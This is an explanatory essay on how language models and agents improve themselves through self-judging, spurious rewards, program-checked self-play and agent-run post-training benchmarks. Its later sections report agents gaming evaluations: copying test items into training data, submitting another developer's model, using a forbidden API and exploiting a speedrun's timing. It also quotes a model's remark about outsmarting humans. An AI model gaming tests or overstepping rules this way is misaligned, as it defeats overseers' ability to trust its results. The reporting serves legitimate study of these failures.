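Alternatively, the developers can ask the model whether its answer is correct. This can help if the model recognises right answers more reliably than it produces them, as most people do with a crossword clue. Yuda Song and colleagues call the difference the generation–verification gap. Shafayat and colleagues define it as the chance that the answer selected from several candidates is right (verification accuracy) minus the chance that a single answer is right (generation accuracy). In the five-vote example, the gap is +8 percentage points at p = 0.6. At p = 0.4 it is −8, or +20 with six scattered wrong answers.

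Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, studied this on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. If Ann were a knave, Bob would have to be a knight, but then his statement would be false. So Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave. These puzzles have exactly one solution, and adding people makes them harder.

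The researchers used Google's Gemma 3 models. A model wrote several solutions to each puzzle, and then the same model, under different instructions, judged each solution several times. A solution counted as good if a large enough share of the verdicts were "correct", and as bad if a large enough share were "incorrect". The researchers discarded the unclear cases and trained the model to prefer the good solutions to the bad ones. In a more elaborate version, the model revised solutions it had judged wrong, and each training pair consisted of a rejected attempt and its accepted revision. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same models with verdicts based on the true solutions. All training in this comparison used puzzles with two or three people, and the tests used puzzles with up to eight.

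| Model | Before training | Own verdicts, best simple version | Own verdicts with revision | Verdicts from true solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The smallest model hardly gained, and three of the four settings for the required share of verdicts made it worse. The largest model came close to the result with true solutions, which suggests that self-judging improves with a model's ability. However, the comparison somewhat favors the largest model, because the runs with true solutions did not include revision and because choosing the best setting from the test scores requires true answers.

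More rounds helped the 4B model only a little. Three rounds on its own verdicts brought it to 44.1%, and moving from easier to harder puzzles brought it to 44.8%. Training on the same sequence of puzzles with true solutions brought it to 53.3%. The gap was clearest on puzzles with six to eight people, where the model started at 10.3%. None of the self-judging runs got it beyond about 21%, but one round on its own verdicts followed by one with true solutions brought it to 30.2%. When the model trained on more open-ended math problems, self-judging added only 1.6 points on MATH-500. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't reliably tell a sound argument from a plausible but flawed one.

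These experiments excluded true answers from the self-judging runs, but the models had learned to judge from earlier training on human text and instructions, so the loop was closed only after that training. Other methods with similar names do use true answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes one, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), in which a model that can't solve a problem receives the answer and writes an explanation that leads to it. The explanation then becomes training data. He et al. report preliminary evidence that training with self-verification keeps improving a model without the usual collapse and without human-supplied answers. But they classify self-verification as an external reward, because it exploits tasks whose solutions are easier to check than to find.

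### Sharpening

Audrey Huang and colleagues propose that training a model on its own grades "sharpens" it, making it more likely to give the answers it already favours. In a paper on internal rewards in general, He and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They add that this training succeeds if the model's initial confidence correlates with correctness and fails badly if it doesn't.

One test is to compare how often a model solves a problem on a single attempt with how often it does so at least once in many attempts. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has about a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts (1 − 0.9³²). Training could therefore raise its single-attempt success rate from 10% to nearly 100% while barely changing its 32-attempt rate. Qi and colleagues found that self-judging improved the Gemma models' single-attempt accuracy but left the share of puzzles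 solved within 32 attempts largely unchanged.

Sharpening is more valuable than this suggests. For someone who can't recognise the one good answer among 32, a model that gives it first is a better tool. Sharpening can also work across many problems at once. Wilson and colleagues' corrected majorities are hard to explain if the model merely became surer of each answer, but they make sense if it became more consistent in using a method that usually works. It could then give new answers to some problems without having learned a new method.

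### When random rewards work

The results hardest to reconcile with the claim come from experiments whose rewards carried no information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500 problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
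| The true answer | 29.1 |
| The majority answer of the untrained model | 27.1 |
| A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

For the wrong-answer reward, the researchers selected problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded only that answer. The coin-toss reward ignored the response. The external-signal form of the claim, taken literally, implies that neither reward should work.

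The model's existing habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning explains much of the improvement. It already did this in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. It was right in 60.9% of these responses and 28.0% of the others. Training with random or wrong rewards raised the share of responses with code to more than 90%. Making the model begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, which was a large part of the improvement. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no such habit, from 36.8% to 15.2%.

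Random rewards may strengthen a good habit because of how group-relative policy optimisation limits updates. The method subtracts the average reward, so the expected push from random rewards is zero. But it also limits how far an update can change a word's probability, in proportion to its previous value. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. The limit therefore holds back rare words more than common ones, which favours what the model already tends to do. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, random rewards no longer gave a dependable gain, although single runs still got better or worse by chance. They made the limit their main explanation in a revision of February 2026, which also says that such gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

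Others suspect that the model had seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly generated calculation problems. Correct rewards gave steady improvement, random and wrong rewards gave unstable results, and rewarding the opposite of the correct verdict caused a rapid collapse.

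Shao and colleagues' own results on the AIME competition support the same conclusion. On the 2024 problems, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each added 10.2 points, while rewards for correct answers added 15.3. On the 2025 problems, written after the models' training data ended, rewards not based on the correct answer changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. These figures are noisy because each competition has so few problems.

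Contamination probably doesn't fully explain the gains. *Checking the Checkers* also describes work in which researchers found gains in models outside the Qwen family. They judged the effect of the limit on updates too small to explain these gains, and thought the strength of the starting model mattered more. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that training with random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's output is. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained models with random rewards on meaningless strings of text. The results depended strongly on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the string. Even when the reward is unrelated to correctness, the instruction can bring out useful behaviour for the random updates to reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause of the gains as an open question.

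There is also a simpler reason to doubt the size of the gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat better prompting alone, such as showing the model a few worked examples. Shao and colleagues themselves found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was so sensitive to its prompt that adding irrelevant placeholder text could raise its score considerably.

The experiments show that a model's score can rise without information about correctness. But they don't offer a way to keep improving, because the gain depends on a useful habit the model already has. Nor do they show how to tell beforehand whether a model has one. The same rewards usually either didn't help or harmed Llama models and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the researchers learned which models had improved by testing them against true answers.

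The success of majority voting is harder to interpret because random rewards achieved about four fifths of the same gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model in most of Shafayat and colleagues' experiments. When Shao and colleagues tried a similar voting method on ten models, it worked consistently on the Qwen models and, with few exceptions, did little for the others. The logic-puzzle results are less open to this doubt because they came from a different family of models, which were unlikely to have memorised the puzzles.

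## A model that sets itself problems a program can check

A majority vote among a model's answers fails when the model keeps making the same mistake, because the same model produces and judges the answers. In a board game, the rules determine whether a player wins, loses or draws, even if both players misjudge the position. A program that plays against itself can therefore generate correctly labelled games for as long as it has computing power. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known example, AlphaZero, which used this method, called self-play, to learn chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess).

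AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, along with a number v, its forecast of the result. Before each move, a search tries many continuations under the rules and returns improved move probabilities. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then reduces the squared error (z − v)² and moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search. If the network forecast +0.2 in a game it went on to lose, the squared error is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training lowers the forecast.

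The chess version overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. Once fully trained, it lost none of 100 games against Stockfish.

Self-play does not always produce this kind of progress. Chen and colleagues note that SPIN, which trains a language model against its own previous version, provably converges to the distribution of its training data. In AlphaZero's games, the rules determined who won, and its opponent was exactly as strong as itself, so the games never became too easy or too hard. A language model that sets itself problems needs other ways to check its answers and to keep the problems at a suitable difficulty.

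### From games to programs

For computer code, the rulebook can be replaced by an interpreter, the software that runs a program and returns its output. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used an interpreter to train a language model that proposes problems and solves them.

Suppose the model proposes a Python function that sorts a list and returns the second item, together with the input [5, 2, 9]. Python runs the function and returns 5, which becomes the correct answer. The model can therefore write the problem without working out the answer. The system accepts the problem if the program runs without errors, avoids certain risky software packages and gives the same output when run again.

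The same function can produce three kinds of problem. In the first, the model gets the function and the input and has to predict the output, 5. In the second, it gets the function and the output and has to find an input. Any input that produces 5 is correct, so [0, 5, 7] is as good as the original list, and Python checks the model's answer by running the function on it and comparing the outputs. In the third, the model gets several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the function, which Python tests on further inputs.

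A right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one −0.5 and a badly formatted one −1. Reinforcement learning with program-checked rewards was already common, but it normally used problems people had collected. In Absolute Zero, the model wrote all its own problems, starting from a single program that returns its input unchanged.

Zhao and colleagues' best-known result came from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model specialised for code. Its average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where its average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although it had practised only on code. The best competing model of the same size in their comparison, trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems, averaged 48.6 on both sets of tests.

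Random rewards also raised the mathematics scores of a Qwen2.5 model, as the previous section described, so Absolute Zero may have produced part of that mathematics gain by drawing out habits the model already had. A Llama model gained only 3.2 points overall from the same method, compared with 4.5 from reinforcement learning on a conventional problem set.

### Why difficulty has to keep up

Zhao and colleagues also reward the model for the problems it proposes. The model attempts each new problem several times, and the reward is 1 minus the success rate, or 0 if the attempts all succeed or all fail. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for one success and 0.125 for seven.

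The reason is easiest to see in group-relative policy optimisation, which learns from differences between attempts at the same problem. If the model succeeds with probability p, a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This is 99% at p = 0.5 but only 8% at p = 0.99 or p = 0.01. A fixed set of problems therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, and the model learns almost nothing from problems far beyond its ability. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) applies this principle to mathematical optimisation problems, discarding those that the model always or never solves. It also limits how many problems share the same structure, so the model does not keep practising one template.

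When the training signal is a reward, a model learns nothing from problems it never solves, because a reward shows only that an attempt failed, not what would have succeeded. But an interpreter also produces the correct output, and developers can train the model on that output directly, as a labelled example. The limit derived earlier, that a model with no chance of a right answer never gains one, does not apply to this kind of training.

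### A growing pool of Lua programs

Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, used this method to train Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion adjustable numbers. The model had to predict what programs in the language Lua print, without writing out any reasoning first.

For example, the model reads part of the Lua manual and writes a program that repeats "ab" three times and prints characters 2 to 4 of the result. The interpreter runs the program and prints "bab". The model then predicts the output four times. Suppose it answers "bab" three times and "aba" once. The wrong answer comes from counting characters from 0, as many languages do, instead of from 1, as Lua does. One wrong prediction is enough for the system to add the program to the training pool, with "bab" as its label. If all four predictions had been right, the system would have left the program out.

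A program that the model predicts correctly with probability r joins the pool with probability 1 − r⁴, which is 94% at r = 0.5, 34% at r = 0.9 and 4% at r = 0.99. The filter thus favours difficult programs, including those the model never gets right.

Three rounds added 300, 600 and 1,200 programs to the pool, for a total of 2,100. In each round, Schröder started again from the original model and trained a new adapter, a small set of extra adjustable numbers, on the whole pool. The newly trained model then proposed and selected the next batch. Schröder ran the procedure four times with different random seeds.

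Three earlier series of experiments led to this design. In one, Schröder rewarded the model's own attempts instead of training it on the interpreter's answers, and the model gained only two to four correct answers on an exam of 889 programs. In the next, the model learned from the interpreter's answers but ran short of useful problems, as the share of its proposed programs that it mispredicted fell from 89% in the first round to 44% in the third. The final design therefore doubled the number of new programs each round.

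### The registered test and the fresh exam

Schröder registered the criterion for success before the run, which prevents a researcher from choosing a favourable test afterwards. Each round had to beat the one before it on the 889-program exam, at a significance level of 5%, in at least three of the four runs. A separate examiner program held the exam, removed any item that matched a training program, and reported only totals. The same people operated the examiner and the training system, so this hid the exam from the model but not from its developers.

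All four runs met the criterion. The original model answered 12 of the 889 programs, and the final models answered between 192 and 241. But the exam contained only programs the original model had failed in four attempts, and Schröder had used it throughout the earlier series. Schröder therefore drew a new exam of 2,340 programs, without selecting for failures, and registered new criteria for it.

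| Model | Programs trained on | Score on the fresh exam |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 8.3% |
| After round 1 | 300 | 8.7% |
| After round 2 | 900 | 13.8% |
| After round 3 | 2,100 | 16.7% |
| Trained once, on the original model's proposals | 900 | 12.4% |
| Trained once, on the original model's proposals | 2,100 | 14.6% |
| Original model, majority of four answers | 0 | 8.1% |
| Original model, allowed to reason first | 0 | at least 47.3% |

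Accuracy doubled, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 4.6 to 12.4 percentage points. The result still didn't meet the new criteria, which required every round to improve accuracy, because the first round added almost nothing.

The first exam did not show this. On the fresh exam, the first round lowered accuracy by 37.1 points on the items the original model had answered correctly and raised it by 3.8 points on the much larger number it had missed. Weighted by their shares of the exam, these changes are about −3.1 and +3.5 points, so they nearly cancel. The first exam was made up of the original model's failures, so it measured the gain but almost none of the loss.

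Schröder found other faults in the original test. Its 889 programs came from only 25 templates, so they were not independent evidence. After a correction for this, the third round's improvement held in only one or two of the four runs. Training noise alone could also produce a passing result. When Schröder retrained one model on the same data with a different random seed, the new version did better on 87 items and worse on 57, enough to count as a real improvement under the test. The average scores on the fresh exam were much steadier, at 16.7% for the final models and 16.9% for their retrained versions.

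### Whether the later rounds helped

The doubling could have come from having more labelled programs or from having better models choose them. To test this, Schröder had the original model propose and select all 2,100 programs, then trained it on them once. It reached 14.6%, so about three quarters of the gain did not depend on better models choosing the programs. The three rounds scored 2.1 points higher, but the interval for that difference (−0.2 to 4.6) includes zero, and the three rounds also used 57% more training steps.

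The system improved itself, but the experiment does not show that the improved model was better at producing the next improvement, which recursive self-improvement requires. An exploratory experiment by Schröder also found no clear advantage in having the improved model write the problems. A 4-billion-parameter model gained an average of 10.9 correct answers out of 46 from problems written by its latest version, 10.9 from problems by its original version and 11.2 from problems by a 27-billion-parameter model, although the experiment could have missed a difference of about two. In Absolute Zero, leaving the proposer untrained lowered the final average only from 46.8 to 45.4.

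The result is also limited because the original model could already do far better, scoring 47.3% in the table, when it reasoned before answering. The training improved its quick answers without taking it past what it could work out slowly. Schröder found no gain on larger tasks either. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on a stronger model's successful software repairs solved 23 of 46 new tasks on average, up from 20, but the difference was not statistically significant. A 27-billion-parameter agent trained on its own experience showed no measurable gain after two rounds, but it had solved about nine in ten of the test tasks from the start.

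### When votes replace the interpreter

On Schröder's exam, the majority answer out of four was no better than a single answer, so labels chosen by vote would mostly have been wrong. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, nevertheless built a self-play system on votes, because they wanted a method for problems that no interpreter can run, such as mathematics questions in ordinary language.

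R-Zero starts with two copies of a model. One, the Challenger, writes questions, and the other, the Solver, answers each of them ten times. The most common answer becomes the label. If p is the share of answers that match it, the Challenger's reward, before a penalty for repetitive questions, is

1 − 2|p − ½|.

This is 1 when half the answers match, 0.4 when eight out of ten do, and 0 when they all do. The Solver trains only on questions for which three to seven of its ten answers match the label.

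This keeps the questions difficult, but it favors those where the vote is least reliable. An ambiguous question can also split the Solver's answers, so the Challenger can earn a high reward for bad wording. Huang and colleagues measured the effect on samples of 200 questions, treating answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o as correct. The voted labels were right 79% of the time in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions were getting harder, since the first-round Solver scored 59% on first-round questions but 47% on third-round questions. By contrast, an interpreter's labels do not become less accurate as programs become harder to predict.

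Even so, R-Zero raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, Absolute Zero raised the same model's score to only 46.4, perhaps because practising on mathematics questions prepares a model better for mathematics tests than practising on Python does. R-Zero's score fell back to 46.5 in the fourth round, and smaller models peaked earlier. Huang and colleagues regard the falling label accuracy as a potential bottleneck.

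In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice of problems affects stability more than the reward does. A strict filter on which problems entered training prevented collapse with every reward they tried, including agreement among the model's own answers. Without the filter, none of the rewards prevented it. In one combination, giving the proposer access to the true answers sped up collapse, because the clean problems it chose helped the solver settle sooner on answers that agreed but were wrong. However, these findings concern stability, and a model can be stable without improving.

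### What people still supply

Absolute Zero and Schröder's system refute the version of the claim that requires labels for language models, as AlphaZero did for games, because nobody labelled their training problems. They are consistent with the version that requires an external signal, because the interpreter's output does not depend on the model's judgment.

People still did a good deal of the work. They wrote the interpreter, chose the problem formats, set the rules for valid programs and built the exams. They also wrote most of the text and code that the original models had learned from. But they did this work once, and the interpreter can then label millions of programs without more human effort, whereas labeling by hand takes about the same effort for each one.

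Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics and code uses more human work per problem. *Recursive Self-Improvement* also describes how the developers of one model, IMAI-Thinking-1, obtained software-repair exercises. They started with 102 million public pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, and kept those that maintainers had accepted and that changed both the code and its tests. Another AI model then built environments in which the tests could run. The programmers who had written the fixes and tests unintentionally supplied the answer key. Such ready-made checks are harder to find outside code and mathematics.

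### What an interpreter can certify

An interpreter certifies what a program outputs. It cannot certify that predicting the output is worth learning.

In the exploratory work, Schröder found that some of the model's programs printed "random" numbers from a fixed starting value. They printed the same numbers every time, so they passed the checks, but their output depended on the internal workings of the random number generator. After training on such programs, all of them correctly labelled, one model went from 0 to 4 out of 4 on the skill it was practising, while its correct answers on other skills fell from 35 to 20. When asked for the numerical code of a string's first character, it answered 97, the code for "a", whatever the string was. The system rejected this model after testing its other skills, and Schröder then excluded programs that use random numbers or the clock.

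An interpreter also checks only the final answer, not the reasoning that led to it. The Llama model trained with Absolute Zero once wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues concluded that such systems still need human oversight.

A model rewarded for posing difficult problems can learn to write artificially complicated ones that earn the reward but don't help the solver. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) attributes the plateaus of long self-play runs to this behavior. In its remedy, the model also acts as a guide and scores each proposed problem for clarity and for relevance to target problems that remain unsolved. The researchers tested this on theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter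 model that had four attempts at each.

*CompassPlay* (2026) estimates a problem's value from its effect on the solver. It compares the update the proposed problem would cause in the solver with the update from a set of reference problems, and rewards the proposer when the two point in similar directions. In its coding experiments, the reference problems come from a fixed outside collection with known solutions, so however many problems the proposer generates, that collection determines which ones count as useful.

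## Agents that improve another model's training against a fixed score

Some machine-learning research can be checked by running it, much as code can be checked with an interpreter. To compare two training methods, researchers can train a model with each and compare the models' test scores. An agent can do the same. It edits the training program, runs it, reads the score and decides what to try next, without needing anyone to tell it which ideas are good.

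The agents in the experiments below worked on other, much smaller models. This resembles work that people at AI companies do to produce their next model. It is not self-improvement, as an agent rewriting its own code might be, because a better small model does not make the agent better.

### Ten hours on one chip

A base model, which has only learned to predict the next word, can continue a text but often fails to answer a question in the form the user wants. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training, which includes reinforcement learning and training on example answers. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, tested whether agents can post-train a model on their own.

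Each agent received a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion adjustable numbers, a test on which to improve it, internet access, one H100 GPU (a powerful chip for training AI models) and ten hours. It received no starting code or training data. Pairing each of four base models with each of seven tests gave 28 tasks. The agent could choose any training method, but it could not train on the test questions, alter the test software or submit a different model. A language model inspected each agent's code for violations, and a run that broke the rules got the base model's original score.

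In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Google's Gemma-3-4B to do well on HumanEval, a test in which a model completes Python functions from their descriptions. The base model solved none of 20 sample problems. The agent found a public collection of coding exercises, wrote a filter to remove any that matched the test, and began training on 203,178 examples. After almost six hours, the training hit a time limit before it could finish. The agent cut the number of examples to 20,000, and the trained model scored 28.7%. With 48 minutes left, the agent trained again on 30,000 examples, and the score rose to 37.3%. Claude's part in the run cost $4.62.

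Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent in the March 2026 paper. The table gives its scores in per cent, averaged over the four base models.

| Test | Base models | Base models shown worked examples | After training by Claude Opus 4.6 | Developers' own versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
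| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| BFCL (calling other programs) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The average is weighted so that raising the base models to the level of the developers' versions on any one test adds about 6.2 points. The agent gained 15.7 of a possible 43.6 points, including 5.5 from BFCL, where a model has to write a correctly formatted request to another program. On the other six tests combined, the trained models did slightly worse than untrained ones whose prompts contained a few worked examples.

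The base models therefore had more ability than their first scores suggest. Rank and colleagues point out that base models often fail because they put a correct answer in the wrong format. They expect that teaching format and instruction-following alone could bring an agent to around 30%. Reaching the developers' level would probably take other methods, such as reinforcement learning or training on a stronger model's output.

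But scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, averaged 17.1%. The ICML 2026 version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent, while the developers' versions are still at 51.1%. Companies have since replaced the models behind the agents in the March table, so the gap is probably smaller now.

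Agents beat the models' developers on a few narrow tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's own version, and an agent brought SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for its developer's version. Google was building a general assistant, whereas the agent could improve one score at the expense of all other abilities. A third win, 33% against 31% on GPQA, is less convincing because it is the best of many attempts and, with 448 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

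The agents almost always trained the other model on example answers, the most familiar method, and spent their effort on choosing data and adjusting settings. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage, and Opus 4.6 did so in just 3% of its tasks. *Agent^2 RL-Bench* found the same preference in a benchmark meant for reinforcement learning, where reinforcement learning gave the best final result in only one environment. So the agents got their right answers mostly from datasets that others had labelled, and used the test score to see which dataset and settings worked.

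### Training on the test

The agents also found ways to raise the score without improving the model. The inspecting model flagged Claude Opus 4.6 for contamination 12 times across 84 runs, and eight of those flags were on HumanEval. In one case the agent copied test problems into its training data, changing them only by adding a suffix to the function names. MiniMax M2.5 put ten copies of the entire GPQA test in its training data. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted Alibaba's finished version of the model it was supposed to train.

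Some violations may have begun as mistakes. The public copy of BFCL stores the test questions under the label "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often mistook them for training data. The same agent once noted that it was not allowed to generate training examples with OpenAI's paid API, worked for several hours without success, and then used the API anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in the agent's context by then.

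They also argue that more capable agents are better at finding such exploits, since the best agent had the most violations. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second with 21.6%, had none, so capability alone does not explain the pattern.

A less obvious weakness is that agents could run the target test during their ten hours, as Opus 4.5 did with HumanEval. Opus 4.6 went through individual BFCL failures and wrote training examples to fix them, which the researchers counted as contamination. The rules did not forbid agents from making milder use of the test results by keeping whichever version of a model scored best.

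### Speedruns

A speedrun sets a target result and measures how quickly training reaches it. The best-known one uses nanoGPT, a compact program that trains a language model with 124 million adjustable numbers. Training must reduce the model's average error on unseen text to 3.28. The right answer at each point is the next word in the text, and at that error level the model gives it a probability of about 3.8%, as a geometric mean.

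In August 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect published *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which covers 153 runs by 18 models on a version that counts training steps instead of time. Each agent had eight GPUs, and the longest runs lasted more than a week. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps. They knew a better one existed but couldn't look it up because they had no internet access. The best human entry needed 2,600 steps.

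Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap to the human entry. Claude Opus 5 reached 2,920, Kimi K3 2,930, GPT-5.6 Sol 3,042 and the older GPT-5.5 3,234. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The successful changes, such as limiting the size of updates and averaging the model's weights near the end of training, all resembled published ones.

Almost every model found the same ideas, so they differed in how well they experimented. Weaker models dropped an idea after one unlucky run, or took a crash in their own code as evidence against it. Grok 4.5 twice dropped a useful technique this way. The stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results and went back to rejected ideas after changing something else, because a change that does nothing in one program may help in another. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it tested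 pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

Scoring also showed that some plausible theories were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol built a small simulation of how its optimiser, the part of the program that computes the updates, treats differently shaped tables of numbers. The simulation suggested a cleaner way to scale the updates. In real training, this change raised the error by 0.016, far more than chance would explain.

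Prime Intellect could not tell whether the lack of new ideas was a limit of the models or a result of the setup. A speedrun rewards every small improvement immediately, which favours adjustments to known methods over ideas that take a long time to work. Internet access may also have contributed, since agents in a few trial runs seemed slightly more creative when they could not search for papers.

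In a similar contest with an image classifier, an agent used a method that was new to the contest. The task is to train a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, as fast as possible on one GPU. The record was 1.98 seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat it, but Claude Fable 5 reached 1.828 seconds, which is 7.6% faster. It began training on pictures shrunk from 32 by 32 pixels to 24 by 24, which take less computing, and moved to full size later. People had long used this trick on larger pictures, but not in the public CIFAR-10 records. Opus 4.8 had listed it as a possibility, wrongly assumed that an existing record already used it, and never tried it.

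Fable 5's measured improvement during the runs was 22%. An audit then separated the real savings from changes that exploited how the task was timed. Fable 5 had moved part of the work into an untimed preparation phase, added a 60-second pause before the timed part so that the chip could cool down and run faster, and resubmitted trivially altered copies of one program to try to get a faster machine. In its notes, it used the word "genuine" only for other improvements. Much of the exploitation began after Fable 5 had declared its work finished and the software prompted it to keep improving.

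### Experiment results as a reward

In the speedruns, an agent can learn from earlier experiments only by reading its notes. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether experimental results can also make a model better at coming up with research ideas.

In their loop, a language model called the ideator writes a batch of ideas in ordinary language. A second model, or another copy of the first, turns each idea into changes to a working training program. It writes ten versions in parallel, tries up to twice to repair each one that does not fit the program, and submits the first that does. A scheduler finds free GPUs, the experiment runs, and the score goes back to the ideator. No person or model judges whether the idea sounds good. That matters because expert reviewers in earlier studies often found language models' ideas convincing, but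 the ideas then failed when people tried them.

The researchers built two such environments. In the first, ideas had to improve the reinforcement learning of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, within a fixed time, and the score was the model's accuracy on problems kept out of training. In the second, ideas had to improve nanoGPT in 25 minutes of training, and the score was 1 divided by the error, so a lower error gave a higher score.

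Evolutionary search changes the ideator's prompt but leaves the ideator itself unchanged. After a first batch of ideas, half of the next batch combines earlier ideas that beat the starting program, and the other half has to differ from what the ideator has seen. The share of combinations grows over ten rounds. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this raised the mathematics model's accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. With Claude Opus 4.5, it cut the time nanoGPT needed to reach an error of 3.28 from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, compared with a human record of 2.1 minutes.

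Sonnet 4.5 got the mathematics result by simplifying group-relative policy optimisation. It found that the method worked better here without two of its standard parts, including the limit on the size of updates, and then tuned the remaining settings. The finding may not carry over to other models, because a model from the same Qwen family also improved when Shao and colleagues trained it with random rewards.

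Reinforcement learning updates the model that proposes ideas. Si and colleagues used it on a different model, Qwen3-30B, which wrote 256 ideas per round for the mathematics task and 128 for nanoGPT. The reward for each idea was its experiment's score, or 0 if the experiment crashed. The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds on the mathematics task, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds on nanoGPT. The score of the best idea in each round did not improve on either task.

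Even at the end, the average idea scored below the program the ideator was asked to improve, which would have earned 0.48 on the mathematics task. Fewer crashes could explain the whole rise. If every working idea only matched the starting program, an average of 0.253 would mean 53% of the ideas ran, and 0.343 would mean 71% did.

Reinforcement learning favours whatever scores highest on average. Suppose a safe idea runs nine times out of ten and scores 0.49 when it does, while a bold one runs twice out of ten and scores 0.65. If failed runs score zero, the safe idea averages 0.44 and the bold one 0.13, so training makes the ideator propose the safe one more often. But a researcher who needs only one good result should prefer the bold idea, because ten attempts at it have an 89% chance of at least one score of 0.65, which the safe idea never reaches.

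The ideator behaved as expected from this arithmetic. In the first round on nanoGPT, 51 of its 128 ideas were variants of two simple changes, and in the last round 119 were. Its reasoning also became shorter, probably because ideas that followed long reasoning were more complicated and crashed more often. The researchers tried to prevent this, for example by penalizing similar ideas, but stopped after seeing no clear early benefit.

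Search therefore raised the score of the best idea, while reinforcement learning raised only the average score. This does not prove that search is better in general, because it used stronger models. Even with search, only Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas in later rounds, while Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early.

### Cheap, fast and hard to dispute

These experiments were possible because each score took little time or money to get. A CIFAR-10 run takes two seconds, and the GPU time for a task in PostTrainBench costs about $30 at most. Many short runs can still use a lot of compute. The 68 rounds of reinforcement learning on nanoGPT each needed 1,024 GPUs for 25 minutes, or up to 29,000 GPU-hours in total. If each experiment had taken a week, as experiments on larger models can, the 68 rounds would have lasted almost 16 months.

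The scores are also hard to dispute, because anyone with the program can repeat the measurement and check whether a model's error on a fixed text has fallen below 3.28. The two PostTrainBench tests of writing and health advice are closer to ordinary judgement, since another language model grades the answers.

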